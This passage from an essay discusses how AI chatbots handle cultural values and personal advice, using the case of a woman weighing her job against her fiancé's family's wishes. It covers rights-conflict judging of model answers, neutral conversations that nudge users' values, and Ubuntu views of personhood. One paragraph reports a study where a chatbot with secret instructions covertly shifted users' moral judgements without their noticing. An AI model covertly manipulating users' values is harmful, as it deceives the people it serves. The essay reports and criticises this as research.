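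Three language models then judged whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or with one of three regional charters, and the majority decided. The last four columns show the percentage of answers they judged conflicting.

| Model | Correlation, Western | Correlation, democratic | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
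| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the risk of discriminatory answers rises as models represent more cultures. Their figures support this only weakly. GPT-4 has the fewest conflicts under every document, but the pattern among the other four models is uneven. BLOOM, the least Western model, has more conflicts than GPT-3.5 under the Universal Declaration and slightly fewer under all three regional charters.

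The answers to the question closest to the woman's case support the same conclusion. The question is whether men, not women, should earn the money to provide for the family. GPT-3.5 and Qwen both answered that men should, although GPT-3.5's answers were the closest to those of Western countries. The judges found that this answer conflicts with the Universal Declaration's article on equal rights in marriage.

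The judging is also too rough for such small differences. The researchers checked 150 judgements and found 91 percent correct. But since only about one answer in seven counted as a conflict, a judge that never reported one would probably be right about 86 percent of the time. The difference between GPT-3.5 and BLOOM on the Universal Declaration is 1.7 percentage points, or about five of the survey's 279 questions. Some verdicts are also strange. The judges counted it as a violation when GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" kept from running in elections, although this answer describes an abuse without approving of it.

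Developers therefore shouldn't use closeness to the West as a stand-in for respect for rights. They could instead tell a model directly which rights to respect, regardless of the survey results. This needn't mean imposing a Western document, since Zhou and colleagues note that the regional charters also affirm dignity and equality. The woman's government may have signed a charter that supports her while most of its citizens would tell her to resign, so "her country's values" could support either answer.

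### Setting out several views

Respecting her rights rules out some answers, such as telling her she must obey, but it doesn't settle whether she should keep the job. A model could therefore describe what her fiancé's family may be worried about, what she might lose by resigning, and how other couples have managed. It could then ask what matters most to her. This approach fits the evidence that people in the same country rarely all agree. In Borah and colleagues' study, participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country.

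This approach doesn't need relativism either. A model can present several views because it is unclear which is right, or because the decision is the user's. The approach would be relativist only with the further claim that whatever the user values is right for her, which applies relativism to one person instead of a society.

In practice, a model has to choose which considerations to mention and how much to write about each. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether conversations meant to be neutral change people's priorities. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, someone has to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner prefers to live.

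Everyone wrote about the first and third dilemmas unaided. Before writing about the second, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending anything or promoting any values.

After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled 19 short descriptions of people, from 1 to 6. The researchers grouped the answers into four kinds of value and calculated

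personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Openness to change covers independence and novelty, self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers tradition and security, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating from their ratings, so that people who rated everything highly wouldn't distort the comparison.

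Compared with people who only read the summary, those who talked with a model moved toward personal focus by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These effects were small to medium (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had disappeared by the third dilemma. More than half of the shift came from self-enhancement, and unadjusted ratings of concern for others fell by at most 0.20 points.

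Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects the models' own Western leaning. This is possible, but they didn't measure whether the models gave more weight to personal considerations. The conversations also took several minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra thinking may itself have had an effect. And the shift doesn't fully match the models' leaning, since the models in Tang and colleagues' study were close to neutral on competition, whereas the users here moved mainly toward achievement and power.

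The study doesn't show that the conversations changed anyone's advice, because the researchers didn't score which option participants recommended. All the participants were Americans advising strangers. The result could be different for a woman in Bangladesh who is deciding about her own marriage and might return to the chatbot many times.

Deliberate persuasion seems to have much larger and more lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their judgements. The chatbot shifted their judgements by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, toward either stricter or more lenient views, and the effects were larger two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot didn't change their judgements. The participants didn't notice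 the attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

This is a strong reason not to design a chatbot to move its users toward any set of values, whether their country's or the developer's. An open recommendation differs from covert persuasion and may have less effect. Still, on this limited evidence, presenting several views seems the safer default.

Following the user's own values is hard when they conflict, and the woman wants both the job and a peaceful start to her marriage. Agreeing with whatever she said last would not help her. The model could ask whether she would still want to resign if nobody expected it, or whether she would regret losing the work more than the quarrel. If she decides she would rather stay at home, the model should help her do so. If she says her fiancé has threatened her, it should talk about her safety first.

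### Is it her decision alone?

Asking the woman what she wants may already assume too much. Parekh notes that even liberals can understand the individual in several ways, including communal and religious ones. The researcher Sabelo Mhlambi draws a deeper criticism from Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". According to The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi argues that the development of AI has depended on a traditional Western view of personhood as rationality. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains the alternative view that someone is marked as a person by how they try to strengthen their relationships with others.

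On this view, the woman works out what she wants partly by talking with her fiancé, her parents and her colleagues, rather than coming to the chatbot with settled wishes that her family can respect or ignore. Her decision will also change their relationships with one another. A model that followed this view might help her prepare for a conversation with her fiancé before helping her list the advantages of each option. It might also ask what he would be willing to give up.

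This claim about what persons are goes further than the psychological finding that many people define themselves through their relationships. People could be mistaken about themselves, whether they describe themselves as relational or independent. The claim doesn't depend on relativism either. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi uses Ubuntu to explain how automated decisions harm people in general, not only Africans.

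Ubuntu also doesn't mean that the family, or the majority, always wins. In an interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) quotes, Mhlambi says Ubuntu has "a strong commitment to equity and empowerment" and stresses the dignity of everyone affected. A husband who expects his wife to give up work she values, and offers nothing in return, isn't treating the relationship as mutual.

This may change the advice most where the woman's choices affect people who aren't in the conversation. University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) gives the example of privacy. The usual liberal model lets each person decide who may use their data, while relational approaches also take into account that data about one person affects others. To get good advice, the woman may tell the chatbot about her fiancé's debts and temper without his agreement. A model that accounts only for her consent would overlook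 his interests.

The main difficulty arises when the people involved have unequal power. Mhlambi accepts that seeking fairness and consensus is slow, but the bigger risk for the woman is that "consensus" will mean giving in to her fiancé's family. A defender of Ubuntu can reply that an agreement reached under pressure isn't a real consensus. To tell the two apart, though, a model would have to determine whether she could refuse without losing her home or safety, which is very close to Okin's question about who is able to leave.
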